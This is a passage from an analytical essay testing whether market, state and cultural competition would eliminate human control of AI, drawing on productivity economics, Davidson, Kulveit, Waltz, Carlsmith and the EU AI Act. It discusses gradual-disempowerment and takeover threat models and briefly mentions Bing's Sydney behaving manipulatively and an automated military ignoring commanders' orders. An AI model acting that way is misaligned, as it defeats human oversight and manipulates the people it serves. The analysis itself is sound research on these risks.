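*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reviews evidence that inefficient firms are common, which they would not be if markets selected strongly. Within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made, on average, 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. In China and India the ratio was more than five. A firm that spends an extra 1 or 2 per cent of its revenue on human control is well within the range of inefficiency at which real firms survive.

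Markets select against inefficiency to some extent. Syverson reports that more productive businesses are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied. But a plant typically keeps only 60 to 80 per cent of its productivity advantage from one year to the next, which leaves 8 to 33 per cent after five years. Some of this decline is probably measurement error, but the rest means that selection has only a few years to act on an advantage before it shrinks.

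American retailing gives a rough idea of how fast a productivity advantage shifts market share. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2018) reports that large national chains are about 35 per cent more productive than firms with a single shop. Single-shop firms' share of sales and employment fell from a half to a third between 1977 and 2007, which implies that they grew about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than other retailers (ln 2 / 30). At that pace, their share would take another 65 years to fall to a tenth. Retailing is also the sector where earlier research found replacement to be strongest. If a 35 per cent advantage moved the market this slowly, the effect of a 1 per cent cost would be hard to detect.

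Studies that follow individual firms find an even weaker link between productivity and growth. In *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues examined large samples of Italian and French industrial firms. Efficient firms earned persistently higher profits, but they grew only slightly faster, if at all. Productivity accounted for roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the variation in growth.

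Dosi and colleagues' study of four countries used a method that gives productivity more credit, and the figure rose to between 14 and 19 per cent. Nearly all of it came from changes in firms' productivity rather than from how productive they already were. In the typical industry, a firm that became 1 per cent more productive sold about 0.2 per cent more that year, and then its growth returned to normal. These are associations, and if anything they overstate the effect of productivity on sales, because factors the study could not measure, such as research spending, probably raise both.

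This finding undermines any use of the growth-gap formula that assumes a more efficient firm grows faster every year. Suppose a firm dismisses its reviewers and becomes 5 per cent more productive. On these estimates, its sales rise by an extra 1 per cent, but only once. To sustain a growth gap of 2 points, firms without human control would have to raise their productivity by 10 percentage points more than the others every year. That could happen if AI systems kept redesigning the work and human review slowed each redesign. But this requires much more than lower costs, and the three texts contain no argument for it.

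Young firms have smaller reserves, so they might face harsher selection. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed American firms from their founding in 2004 until 2011. Profitability had a negligible effect on their growth and no significant effect on their survival. Higher productivity helped with both but explained only a modest part of the differences between firms. In older work on American manufacturing cited in the study, nearly 30 per cent of the firms that closed came from the most productive groups. Other research it reviews found that owners who get satisfaction from the work itself tolerate poor results for longer. An owner who cares about keeping people in charge could do the same.

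Revenue data can also mislead, since a firm may look productive only because it charges high prices. In 2008 Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied products whose prices and quantities they could observe separately. They found that efficient plants tended to charge less, and that demand for a plant's output mattered more for its survival than its efficiency did. A bank whose customers want a person to look at their case may therefore outlast a cheaper rival.

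The strength of selection also changes over time. Decker and colleagues found that productivity differences between American firms widened after 2000, while firms' growth and survival responded less to those differences. Among young high-technology firms, the response fell to between half and two thirds of its 1990s peak. They attribute the decline to greater obstacles to expanding and shrinking. In high-technology manufacturing, though, the response had strengthened during the 1980s and 1990s, while computers were spreading through the economy, and AI might strengthen it again.

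Research on other countries also suggests that selection is slow or partial. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, found in tax records that firms of middling productivity expanded their fixed assets fastest. Kondziella (2026), in *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion*, found that Swedish firms became more unequal in size between 1997 and 2017, mainly among older firms. In Kondziella's model, a widening productivity gap reproduces this pattern, but lower expansion costs do not. More productive Swedish firms do seem to outgrow the others, but the difference takes many years to build up.

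None of these studies measured human control, and nearly all their data come from before AI agents existed. Based on their results, a small extra cost alone is unlikely to eliminate firms within a decade or two. The studies provide much less evidence about the effect of a rival that works several times as fast.

### Newcomers that bring control back

Selection also has to outpace the arrival of new firms that keep people in charge. Suppose newcomers take a share m of the market each year, and a proportion q of them have human control. If s is the share of the market under human control, it changes each year by about:

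−g·s·(1 − s) + m·(q − s)

The first part is the loss through selection, and the second is the effect of newcomers. The human-controlled share of the market stops falling when the two cancel out. If newcomers take 2 per cent of the market a year and half of them have human control, that share settles at about 29 per cent when the growth gap is 2 percentage points, 9 per cent when it is 10, and 2 per cent when it is 50.

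Founders' choices can matter as much as the growth gap. If only one new firm in twenty keeps people in charge, human-controlled firms settle at about 2.5 per cent of the market, even with a growth gap of 2 percentage points. Licensing rules could raise the proportion of new firms that keep people in charge, as could customers who distrust a new company's software. Such firms have to keep entering the market, however, because about half of new firms close within five years.

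### Market power and outside money

A firm with a patent or no local competitors may make a profit of 20 per cent of revenue, and can easily spend 1 per cent of revenue on human control. Consistent with this, the study of start-ups found weaker selection in more concentrated industries. But market power protects a dominant firm whatever its practices, so if that firm has already handed its decisions to AI, a newcomer that keeps humans in control may be unable to displace it even with a better product.

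Profit also matters less when firms can raise money elsewhere. Dosi and colleagues note that in the standard evolutionary models, more productive firms outgrow others only if capital markets are imperfect, so that firms must finance much of their growth from their own earnings. Investors' beliefs keep inferior firms in business in Blume and Easley's examples, and they can also create a larger growth gap than any firm could by saving on reviewers. A start-up with $10 million that raises another $90 million has ten times as much to spend, regardless of its earnings. But investors who fear lawsuits may prefer firms that keep human oversight.

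Owners can also make a firm cut a small cost much sooner than slow growth would. Suppose a firm with $100 million of revenue earns $10 million, and would earn $11 million without its oversight staff. If investors value firms at fifteen times yearly profit, removing those staff would raise the firm's value from $150 million to $165 million. A buyer could take over the firm, abolish oversight and keep the difference within a year. In practice, buyers often have to pay a fifth or more above the market price, so a 10 per cent gain would seldom justify a takeover alone. Existing shareholders can demand the change without paying anything, though a founder or charity with enough votes could refuse. The firm would then be switching under pressure from its owners, even if it were not losing any customers.

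### Would a few powerful actors compete themselves out of control?

If a few companies and states hold most of the power that AI brings, their decisions matter more than gradual selection among many firms. The AI researcher Tom Davidson raises this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that most people could lose influence once nobody needs their work, but doubts that everyone would. He expects a few AI companies and a few states, chiefly the United States and China, to dominate, with perhaps dozens of people in charge of them. If AI is aligned with its operators, these people can ask highly capable assistants for the truth and get a warning when they are about to lose control. Davidson asks why they would still compete so fiercely that they lose it. He argues that the gradual disempowerment paper never compares the strength of the competitive pressure with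 the leaders' interest in staying in charge.

He gives several reasons to expect that interest to win. One is Christiano's reply to Critch that owners can let AI make money unsupervised and decide later how to use it. In an extreme case, leaders could wait in a bunker while their AI systems compete, then take charge of whatever the systems have won. He also argues that few parties would need to agree, that governments can regulate companies, and that AI could help with negotiations. Davidson guessed that a future in which all people lose power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

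He also describes the leaders' situation as an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. Suppose two companies each earn 3 a year if both keep human control and 1 if both abandon it. A company that abandons it alone earns 5, and the other earns nothing. The company that cheats gains 2 in the first year but loses 2 in every later year if the other retaliates. Cooperation is therefore stable if both companies value next year's income at least half as much as this year's.

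This calculation assumes that the cheated company can still retaliate a year later. If its growth rate is 10 points lower than its rival's, it is about 10 per cent behind after a year. In the example of weekly cycles, where the gap is 127 points, it is only 28 per cent as large as its rival, and retaliation may come too late. Davidson's argument is therefore strong when competitors pull ahead slowly, but weaker when one can win within months.

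In the comments, Kulveit disputed that dozens of people control a state or a large corporation. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution, and expects an institution's AI systems to serve its interests too. Britain still collects customs in the monarch's name, although the monarch now has little say over the money. Another commenter objected that British kings lost their power through rebellion, execution and the threat of both, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. Davidson asked why leaders who saw their power slipping would not change the AI's goals. Kulveit's answer is plausible for a government with many officials and rules, but less so for a company whose founder holds most of the votes.

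Another of the paper's co-authors argued that leaders might knowingly accept a bad deal, in which they would be rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI would take over afterwards. People who refused would then have to keep up with those who accepted, because they need power in the short term to have any in the long term. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to share the gains. The co-author also expected safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition would keep people from using safe AI even if they knew how to build it. Davidson thought this argument depended on the AI being misaligned, since people could hand their affairs to aligned systems that represented them.

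The pressure on owners who refuse the bargain depends on how much faster it makes wealth grow. If two owners start equally rich and the bargain adds 2 percentage points a year to the growth of the one who accepts, the one who refuses still has 27 per cent of their combined wealth after fifty years. If it adds 20 points, she has less than 0.01 per cent.

Davidson also built the strongest case he could against his own objection. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. The AI systems do not seek power, but they divert much of what they produce to purposes that nobody values. Owners have to use these systems to keep up, and the owners adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree to stop. Countries could not trust each other's AI to keep a promise, because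 checking an AI would mean letting a rival's AI inspect its code and training data. Davidson found this scenario coherent but unlikely, partly because he expects power to be more concentrated, which would make agreement easier.

He then asked whether it could happen even with aligned AI. Companies might stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery, and might come to believe what their own AI tells them. A few careful people could still tell their AI to invest for them and keep their share of the world's wealth. But that share might be less than 1 per cent, and if everyone votes on how to use the world's resources, they would be outvoted.

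## Checking the claim for states and cultures

Davidson expects a few companies and governments to hold most of the power that AI brings. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano claims that a state that slows down AI will soon fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to be at a disadvantage. The evidence about firms helps little here, because there are only about 200 states, they have armies and allies, and they rarely disappear.

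### Waltz's argument about states

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known selection argument about states in his *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states must protect their security or risk decline and destruction, just as firms must earn profits or risk bankruptcy. He expected states that acted prudently to do better than the rest, even when their prudence came from luck rather than calculation. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces this reasoning to Alchian, Friedman and the economist Stephen Enke, although Waltz's book cites none of them.

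Waltz described two mechanisms. One is selection, in which competition eliminates unfit states. The other, which he called socialization, is a form of switching, in which states imitate successful ones.

If the international system punished imprudence severely, reckless great powers should be rare. Mearsheimer, in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), concluded that the greatest strength of Waltz's theory is that it explains how the world should work rather than how it does work.

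### How often states die

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal uses "state death" to mean a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she reports that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, and that about a quarter of all states died violently in that period. Half of the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher's summary of her book *State Death*.

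Even these figures imply slow selection. Fazal notes that there were about a third as many states then as now, or roughly 65. Suppose that all 65 began with a practice that put them at a disadvantage, that only states with the practice died, and that no state gave it up. At one death every three years, half of the 65 would still have the practice after about a century. By contrast, American manufacturing plants that closed within ten years had held 28 per cent of employment.

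State deaths also came in waves, around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars, and geography often decided which states died. Rendall quotes the legal scholar John Setear, who asked whether Switzerland and Sweden had really conducted their foreign policies so much better than Belgium and Norway, which Germany conquered. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others, while the link between power and survival was "tenuous". This is a serious problem for the claim about AI, because even if giving up human control had made a state stronger, the added strength would not reliably have helped it survive.

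Since 1945, it has become very rare for a state to be destroyed by force. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence. Over the same period, new states have appeared far faster than old ones have died. Some new states could restore human control, as new firms can in a market.

This calm may not last. Fazal credits it largely to a norm against conquest, but warns in *Conquest Is Back* (2025) that the norm is crumbling after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Altman doubts in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that the norm did much. Attempts to conquer whole states have declined, but seizures of small, thinly populated areas have not, which suggests that states mainly avoid actions likely to start a war.

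If Altman is right, the protection depends on wars of conquest remaining expensive, and AI might make them cheaper. Fazal writes that occupiers rarely achieve their long-term political aims, and that about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, especially where people had resisted. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest. Such systems might let an occupier keep control where earlier occupiers lost it. This is conjecture, but AI could in this way make selection among states stronger than it has been since 1945.

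### Is falling behind enough?

Waltz answered the objection that few states die by comparing great powers to the firms in an industry with a few large firms. Such firms rarely go bankrupt, but their fortunes rise and fall. Rendall develops this answer, arguing that survival is easy enough for states as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea to manage it, but that remaining a great power is hard. The states that remain great powers, he says, behave as if they wanted as much influence as possible, whatever their leaders believe. He therefore measures a state's fitness by its expected influence, so that Russia counts for more than Romania.

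The approach suits the AI texts, which are about who shapes the future. There is some evidence that success led to further success among states in the past. Cederman and colleagues, in *War Did Make States* (2023), found that European states that grew through war between 1490 and 1790 tended to grow further.

Falling behind does not by itself end human control inside a country, though. Sweden dropped out of great-power politics and, in Rendall's account, had three centuries of relative tranquillity, while Prussia's rise ended in two bids to dominate Europe and the partition of Germany. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and the one that keeps people in charge grows by 2 per cent a year while the other grows by 5 per cent. After fifty years, the second economy is 4.3 times as large as the first. But the first has grown to 2.7 times its original size, and its citizens may still be able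 to choose their government and switch off the country's machines.

Cautious states that fall behind lose influence over the rest of the world, which matters if humans no longer control the leading states. Whether people in the cautious states also lose control at home depends on what the stronger states do. A rival could conquer a cautious state or threaten to. It could also supply the AI that the state's hospitals and banks depend on, and dictate how they use it. Christiano briefly claims that cautious states fall behind, but this would lead to disempowerment everywhere only if one of these further steps also occurred.

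Weaker states can also form alliances. Coalitions have repeatedly defeated states that tried to dominate the others, so an aggressive policy can raise a state's influence for a decade and destroy it later. Rendall gives the extreme nationalism of Germany and Japan in the 1930s as an example. However, a protector could insist that its allies connect their air defences to its automated system, and an ally that agreed would give up control without having been defeated.

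Rendall also explains how states can prosper without maximising their influence. Democracies forgo some wars that would increase their influence because voters prefer security. During the Cold War some Western observers feared this would prove fatal, but the Soviet Union competed harder from a smaller economic base and lost. Rendall compares democracies to firms that their workers own and manage. Such firms do not maximise profit, yet often survive for decades, probably because workers who share the earnings work harder and exchange information more freely. Human control might likewise offset some of its disadvantages if officials who can question a decision catch errors that would weaken the state.

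Because there are so few leading states, chance also matters more, as it does when there are few AI models. An election or a leader's illness in one of these states could decide the outcome.

### What governments say about their rivals

Governments might give machines more authority for reasons that have little to do with other states. Besides geopolitical competition and cheaper administration, Kulveit and colleagues list "enhanced control" as an incentive. AI systems that work as intended do not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience, so even a ruler without foreign rivals has a reason to use them. Doing so would increase the ruler's control over the state and reduce everyone else's, at least for as long as the systems obeyed. *What failure looks like* describes commanders issuing an order and finding that the automated military ignores it.

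Rivalry matters more in defence, because weapons are built for use against an opponent. Suppose a ship detects missiles 40 seconds before they hit, and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each interception. The officer has time to approve two, so if four missiles arrive, two get through. A system that fires without approval could stop all four. If the rival can already fire four missiles at once, the navy has an incentive to drop approval. If the navy drops approval because it expects the rival to be able to do so in five years, it is acting on a forecast that may be wrong.

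In both cases, the defence minister could truthfully say that a rival forced the decision. But a navy that changes its practice in time has switched, so the minister's statement would not be evidence of selection. Selection would require navies that kept their officers to lose battles, ships or funding while navies that dropped them grew. Neither text gives an example of a state that declined because it kept people in charge. The navy may also have better options than abolishing approval. An officer could approve one response to a whole volley, or decide in advance where and when the system may fire, as trading firms do when they set limits for their computers.

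Competition for power inside a state can also lead it to make choices that weaken it against other states. Rendall argues that nationalism made states stronger in the Napoleonic Wars because it drew soldiers and effort from the whole population. But Europe's monarchs feared it as a threat to their legitimacy, so they sidelined its advocates, and it remained uncommon until governments learned to use it. Similarly, generals might resist an automated command system that would strengthen the country but make them unnecessary, or support one that keeps them in office even if it weakens the country.

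### Two limits on harmful ideas

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study culture as an evolutionary process. Some ideas and customs, such as recipes and currency, spread largely because they help the people who adopt them. Others are parasitic and exploit psychological weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition between communities limited the harm from parasitic ideas, because communities severely weakened by their customs lost out to others, and the customs usually disappeared with them. They call this protection far from perfect.

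*Gradual Disempowerment* later describes a different limit. An ideology has needed enough living people to hold and spread it, so one that destroyed its followers would destroy itself. Unlike the first limit, this one does not require selection between groups, so it would apply even on an island with a single village. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could weaken both limits, but the historical evidence bears on them differently.

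### When groups select among customs

Competition between groups can remove a harmful custom only if the custom is more common in some groups than in others, and people and ideas don't move between groups so freely that these differences vanish. Groups with more of the custom must also shrink or fail often enough to outweigh its spread within each group.

Suppose two villages are the same size, and 80 per cent of people in the first and 20 per cent in the second follow a harmful custom, so half of all villagers follow it. Over a generation, the first village shrinks by 10 per cent and the second grows by 10 per cent. The selection part of the Price equation is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.1) / 2 − 0.5 = −0.03, so selection alone lowers the share of followers from 50 to 47 per cent. But if the custom also wins over another 5 per cent of the people in each village, the share rises to 52 per cent, and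 the custom spreads even though it harms every village that has it.

Now suppose the villagers trade and intermarry until the shares are 55 and 45 per cent. If the custom does the same harm per follower, the villages grow at nearly equal rates, and selection lowers the overall share by less than a tenth of a percentage point instead of three points. The effect depends on the square of the difference between the villages' shares, so even moderate mixing weakens it greatly.

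Biologists had a similar reason to doubt group selection. Many naturalists once explained altruism by its benefits to the group, but by the 1960s critics pointed out that selfish individuals within the group should reproduce more than altruistic ones. Modern theories allow selection at both levels, and which level has the stronger effect varies by case.

History provides some support for the first limit. Extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan mobilise in the 1930s, and then led to their defeat. Competition between states removed a destructive ideology from power, but only after a world war, and most of the people who had lived under it survived and changed their politics. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili for an opposite case. Once secure borders had removed the threat of conquest, Zaire's dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, did not need a strong army and could concentrate on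 enriching himself. Foreign competition had apparently restrained such rulers.

In other cases, customs have outlived the groups that held them or spread while those groups declined. Poland vanished from the map for more than a century, but enough Poles went on thinking of themselves as a nation to restore it. Rendall argues that Germany copied French nationalism and then overtook France, so the change that strengthened nationalism also reduced French influence. Selection between groups has therefore been a slow and unreliable protection. Conquest has also been rare since 1945, which fits Duvenaud's view that this selection had weakened before AI could affect it.

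Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the milder form of cultural disempowerment with an example that fits this history. Many Indigenous cultures in North America have more means than ever to make art and share knowledge, yet remain marginal within modern states. These cultures survived, but conquest had already taken their people's land and most of their power. Human culture could likewise flourish in a world that it no longer influenced.

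### When ideas no longer need people

The best defence of the paper's argument relies on the second limit, since it works even if groups never compete. Suppose each follower of a belief persuades 0.3 new people a year on average, and the belief ruins half of its followers every year, so that they stop spreading it. The number of followers shrinks by a fifth each year, so the belief dies out. If AI systems persuade another 10,000 people a year, however many followers there are, the number settles at 50,000 (10,000 / (0.5 − 0.3)), and the belief ruins 25,000 people a year indefinitely. A slightly less harmful belief would spread further.

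There is a small precedent for an idea persisting in machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so Sydney entered the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of instruction could bring out similar behaviour even in another company's model. The pattern had survived without a community of believers. But it did little harm, and developers now usually modify their public models to suppress it, so people were still selecting which ideas the machines carried.

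Machines that spread ideas still need people in another way, because they run on chips and electricity that human workers help to produce. An ideology that ruined most of the population would therefore eventually stop the machines that spread it. That dependence ends only if AI can also run the economy without people, so the paper's most extreme cultural outcome depends on its claim about the economy. Much smaller harms do not depend on that claim, because a country of 50 million people could lose 25,000 a year to the belief in the example and still keep its data centres running.

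## Checking whether the advantage lasts once others react

The market-share calculations assumed that the last firm to give up human control gains as much as the first. That is unlikely, because customers, insurers, lawmakers and rivals react as a practice spreads, and their reactions can shrink or enlarge the advantage. A selection argument therefore still has to meet the stable-ranking condition.

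### How a practice changes its own payoff

Failures can cost more when many firms fail together. If one lender's AI system approves too many bad loans, the lender can sell some of its good loans to cover the losses. If lenders with 60 per cent of the market use the same system and make the same error, they all have to sell in the same month, and prices fall. Shared failures are also harder to insure. Suppose each of 100 lenders has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing $50 million. If the losses come at different times, an insurer expects two claims a year and can cover them by charging each lender $1 million. If all the lenders fail together, the insurer owes $5 billion in one year, so it will charge far more or refuse to insure them.

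But careful firms do not always gain when careless ones fail together. Falling prices also hurt the lenders that kept their officers, because they own similar loans. And a government that would let one careless lender close may rescue twenty that fail at once, as governments rescued banks in 2008.

Customers who want a person to review their case may move to lenders that still offer this, and those lenders can charge more as they become rarer. Governments may tighten the rules after a scandal, as American regulators did when they required automatic checks on stock orders.

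But lenders without officers also gain money and allies as they grow. They can campaign against a law that requires sign-off, and a regulator that could easily fine one lender will hesitate to punish most of the industry.

### A threshold model

A small model shows how these reactions combine. Suppose a lender that drops human sign-off saves $10 on each loan and loses $6 through errors that an officer would have caught, so it gains $4. Let x be the share of lending without sign-off. Two further costs depend on x:

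gain per loan = 4 − b·x − p·(1 − x)

The term b·x is the market's reaction, through more expensive insurance, lost customers and joint failures. It rises to b dollars when every lender has dropped sign-off. The term p·(1 − x) is the expected penalty for breaking a law that requires sign-off. It starts at p dollars and falls to zero as lenders without officers become strong enough to get the law weakened or ignored. The first lender to drop sign-off gains 4 − p, and the last gains 4 − b. The share x rises when the gain is positive, either because lenders switch or because those without officers grow faster, and falls when the gain is negative.

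| Penalty p | Market reaction b | Gain to the first lender | Gain to the last lender | Where the market ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2 | $4 | $2 | Control lost |
| $0 | $10 | $4 | −$6 | Mixed, with 40% of lending without sign-off |
| $9 | $10 | −$5 | −$6 | Control kept |
| $9 | $2 | −$5 | $2 | Kept if x starts below 71%, lost if it starts above |

In the mixed market, lenders that keep their officers are never displaced, because dropping sign-off is no longer an advantage once 40 per cent of lending is done without it. The claim that competition eliminates human control holds only in a market where dropping sign-off remains an advantage however much lending is done without it, or in one that has already passed its threshold.

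Where there is a threshold, the timing of a law matters. Suppose parliament passes the law with the $9 penalty but delays its start for some years. Without a penalty the gain is positive, so x rises. If x has reached 50 per cent when the law takes effect, the gain is −$1.50 (4 − 1 − 4.50) and lenders go back to employing officers. If x has reached 80 per cent, the gain is $0.60 (4 − 1.60 − 1.80) and the remaining lenders drop sign-off despite the law.

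Real reactions will not follow straight lines, and they often come late. If bad loans take three years to default, the mixed market could go well past 40 per cent before anybody notices the losses. The model also leaves out partial arrangements such as checking a sample. The model is useful mainly because it separates two kinds of reaction. The market's reaction changes which practice is more profitable, while a penalty only puts a price on breaking a rule and depends on somebody continuing to collect it.

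### Reinforcement between economy, state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues expect the reactions to fail. They consider the objection that the economy, the state and culture keep one another in check, since governments regulate companies and public opinion influences governments. They reply that these connections do not favour people in particular, because a company can use its profits to influence a government just as a government can tax a company. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence policy and attitudes to smoking. This corresponds to the case in the model where the penalty falls as x rises. But many countries now ban tobacco advertising and smoking at work, so a rich industry can delay rules for decades and still lose.

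*Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a remedy in one system can make human control depend more on another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer fear losing their wages, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. A government that regulates AI-made culture gains power over how citizens understand the world. A government that gives voters more say becomes more exposed to AI's influence on their opinions.

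This second argument concerns the value of the remedies and does not change the ranking of firms. Its strength depends on whether people who live on state payments lose their influence. Pensioners in many democracies rely largely on such payments and are still a powerful group of voters, though perhaps only because they have working relatives.

Their third point is that the same incentives act everywhere at once, without any plan. AI companies profit by opposing some regulation, states gain by racing one another, and some people with close relationships to AI systems want to remove the stigma from those relationships. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by getting round it. In the model, likewise, if better AI raises the basic gain from $4 to $10 a loan, a $9 penalty no longer stops the first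 lender from dropping sign-off.

### Conflict and collective action

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains that people in gradual scenarios hardly resist. He thinks people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it, and that this can change the direction of a gradual trend. This complaint is more specific than his objection about one-sided feedback, which is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, since they do discuss checks and balances, though mainly to explain why these might fail.

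He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. But he thinks the workers threatened by AI, who are often highly skilled, may be better placed to organise. One of his examples is the Writers Guild of America, which went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won limits on its use in screenwriting.

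Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws, labour traditions and degrees of state control over companies, so he expects AI to spread at different speeds and meet different resistance. People may even react before AI is very powerful. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, whether or not the technology has arrived. A forecast of disempowerment could then turn out wrong because it led people to prevent it.

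He concedes that none of this guarantees a good result. A failed revolt can strengthen the people in power for decades, and societies that escaped earlier dangers may simply have been lucky. He also accepts that some paths could end in the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues predict. He gives good reasons to put resistance into the model but does not estimate how strong it would be.

Timing probably matters more than Jedlička allows. Screenwriters could win a strike because studios needed their scripts, but a strike costs studios nothing once they can do without human writers. Revolts would also lose force if AI helped governments suppress unrest. Collective action would then work like the penalty in the model, strong while few firms have dropped human control and weak when most have. Both sides could therefore be right about different periods, and the outcome would depend on whether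 people resist before or after the threshold.

### Whether competition has to be constrained

Resistance and agreements are easier when the competitors would rather not race. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what happens when some of them want to race. The talk is about the very long-term future, after AI can do nearly all work better than people.

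Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. A lender's shareholders, for example, can still set its goals after dismissing its staff. He asks whether human values can compete once human labour no longer does.

He then distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, in which both sides would prefer fewer weapons and so would gain from an agreement to stop. He is optimistic about such problems because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to trust.

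The problem is harder when good values are themselves a handicap. Christiano's reply to Critch depends on what Carlsmith calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that someone with good goals can copy any rival's methods. Carlsmith argues that this could fail because a person with good goals may refuse to lie or steal, may have fragile human beings to protect, or may stop to think while a reckless rival moves ahead. His extreme case is a rival with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Such a rival might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. An agreement cannot prevent this, because the rival does not regard the burning as a loss.

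A milder version of this problem can arise in lending. Suppose three lenders want profit, and each would earn more if all of them kept human sign-off than if none did. They can agree to keep it and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. But if the owner of a fourth lender wants the largest market share regardless of profit, he gains nothing by joining, so the others need a rule that he cannot escape.

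Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable constraint on competition, at least against locust-like values. This also frightens him, because an authority strong enough to stop dangerous competitors from arising could become tyrannical or halt progress. He is also unsure how bad a world without such constraints would be. One commenter put the chance that space conflict favours defenders at about 80 per cent, and thought that ignoring locusts might lose only a fifth of the future's value. These numbers are guesses, and the argument has little bearing on the next ten years, when most competitors will be companies that want profit and can bargain.

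Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, because "shark beats gorilla in water, but gorilla beats shark on land." A fully automated lender might undercut one with loan officers but lose to one that checks a sample of its automated decisions and avoids disasters. That third lender might in turn lose customers to the one with loan officers. The three practices would then have no stable ranking, and none would keep its advantage permanently.

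### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of lawmakers acting in advance. Under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can do what the Act expects of them, including halting the system safely. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

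Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. It does not require a person to approve every decision made by other systems. A lender could probably comply by checking a sample of decisions and keeping trained staff ready to intervene, so the law protects the cheaper parts of human control.

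These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation cites delayed technical standards and unfinished national arrangements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

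The exemption for older systems may matter more than the sixteen-month delay. A system already in use when the duties take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private lender that installs a system in November 2027 has a reason to avoid significant design changes. If lending were a market with a threshold, many such systems could push it past the point where the law still works.

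The delay is only weak evidence that competition weakens rules. European banks welcomed it, according to the headline of Clancy (2026), *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the language around the change included "protecting Europe's competitiveness", but considers the Act too demanding and the changes largely cosmetic. Lawmakers postponed the duty of oversight but did not abolish it.

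The duty mostly raises the cost of breaking a rule. myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight* gives the maximum penalty as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which are the same amount for a lender with a turnover of €500 million. If doing without oversight saves that lender €2 million a year, the law deters it only if the yearly chance of the full fine is above 13 per cent (2/15). The law does change the profit ranking itself in one respect, because providers have to build in the means to monitor and stop a system, so a lender that wants to use them no longer has to bear the whole cost of developing them.

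### Promises and agreements between AI companies

Voluntary promises are weaker because they leave the profit ranking unchanged, and breaking them damages only a company's reputation. Competition has already led one company to weaken such a promise. The law firm Cravath (2026) reported that Anthropic had changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public but non-binding safety commitments. Anthropic no longer promises to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous research if it believes it has no significant lead over a competitor. The promise concerned developing risky models rather than keeping people in charge of them, but the change shows a company making its caution depend on its rivals' position.

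According to Lawfare, Anthropic has also said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If reliable verification existed, such a promise could strengthen each company's incentive to be careful, because none would lose ground to the others.

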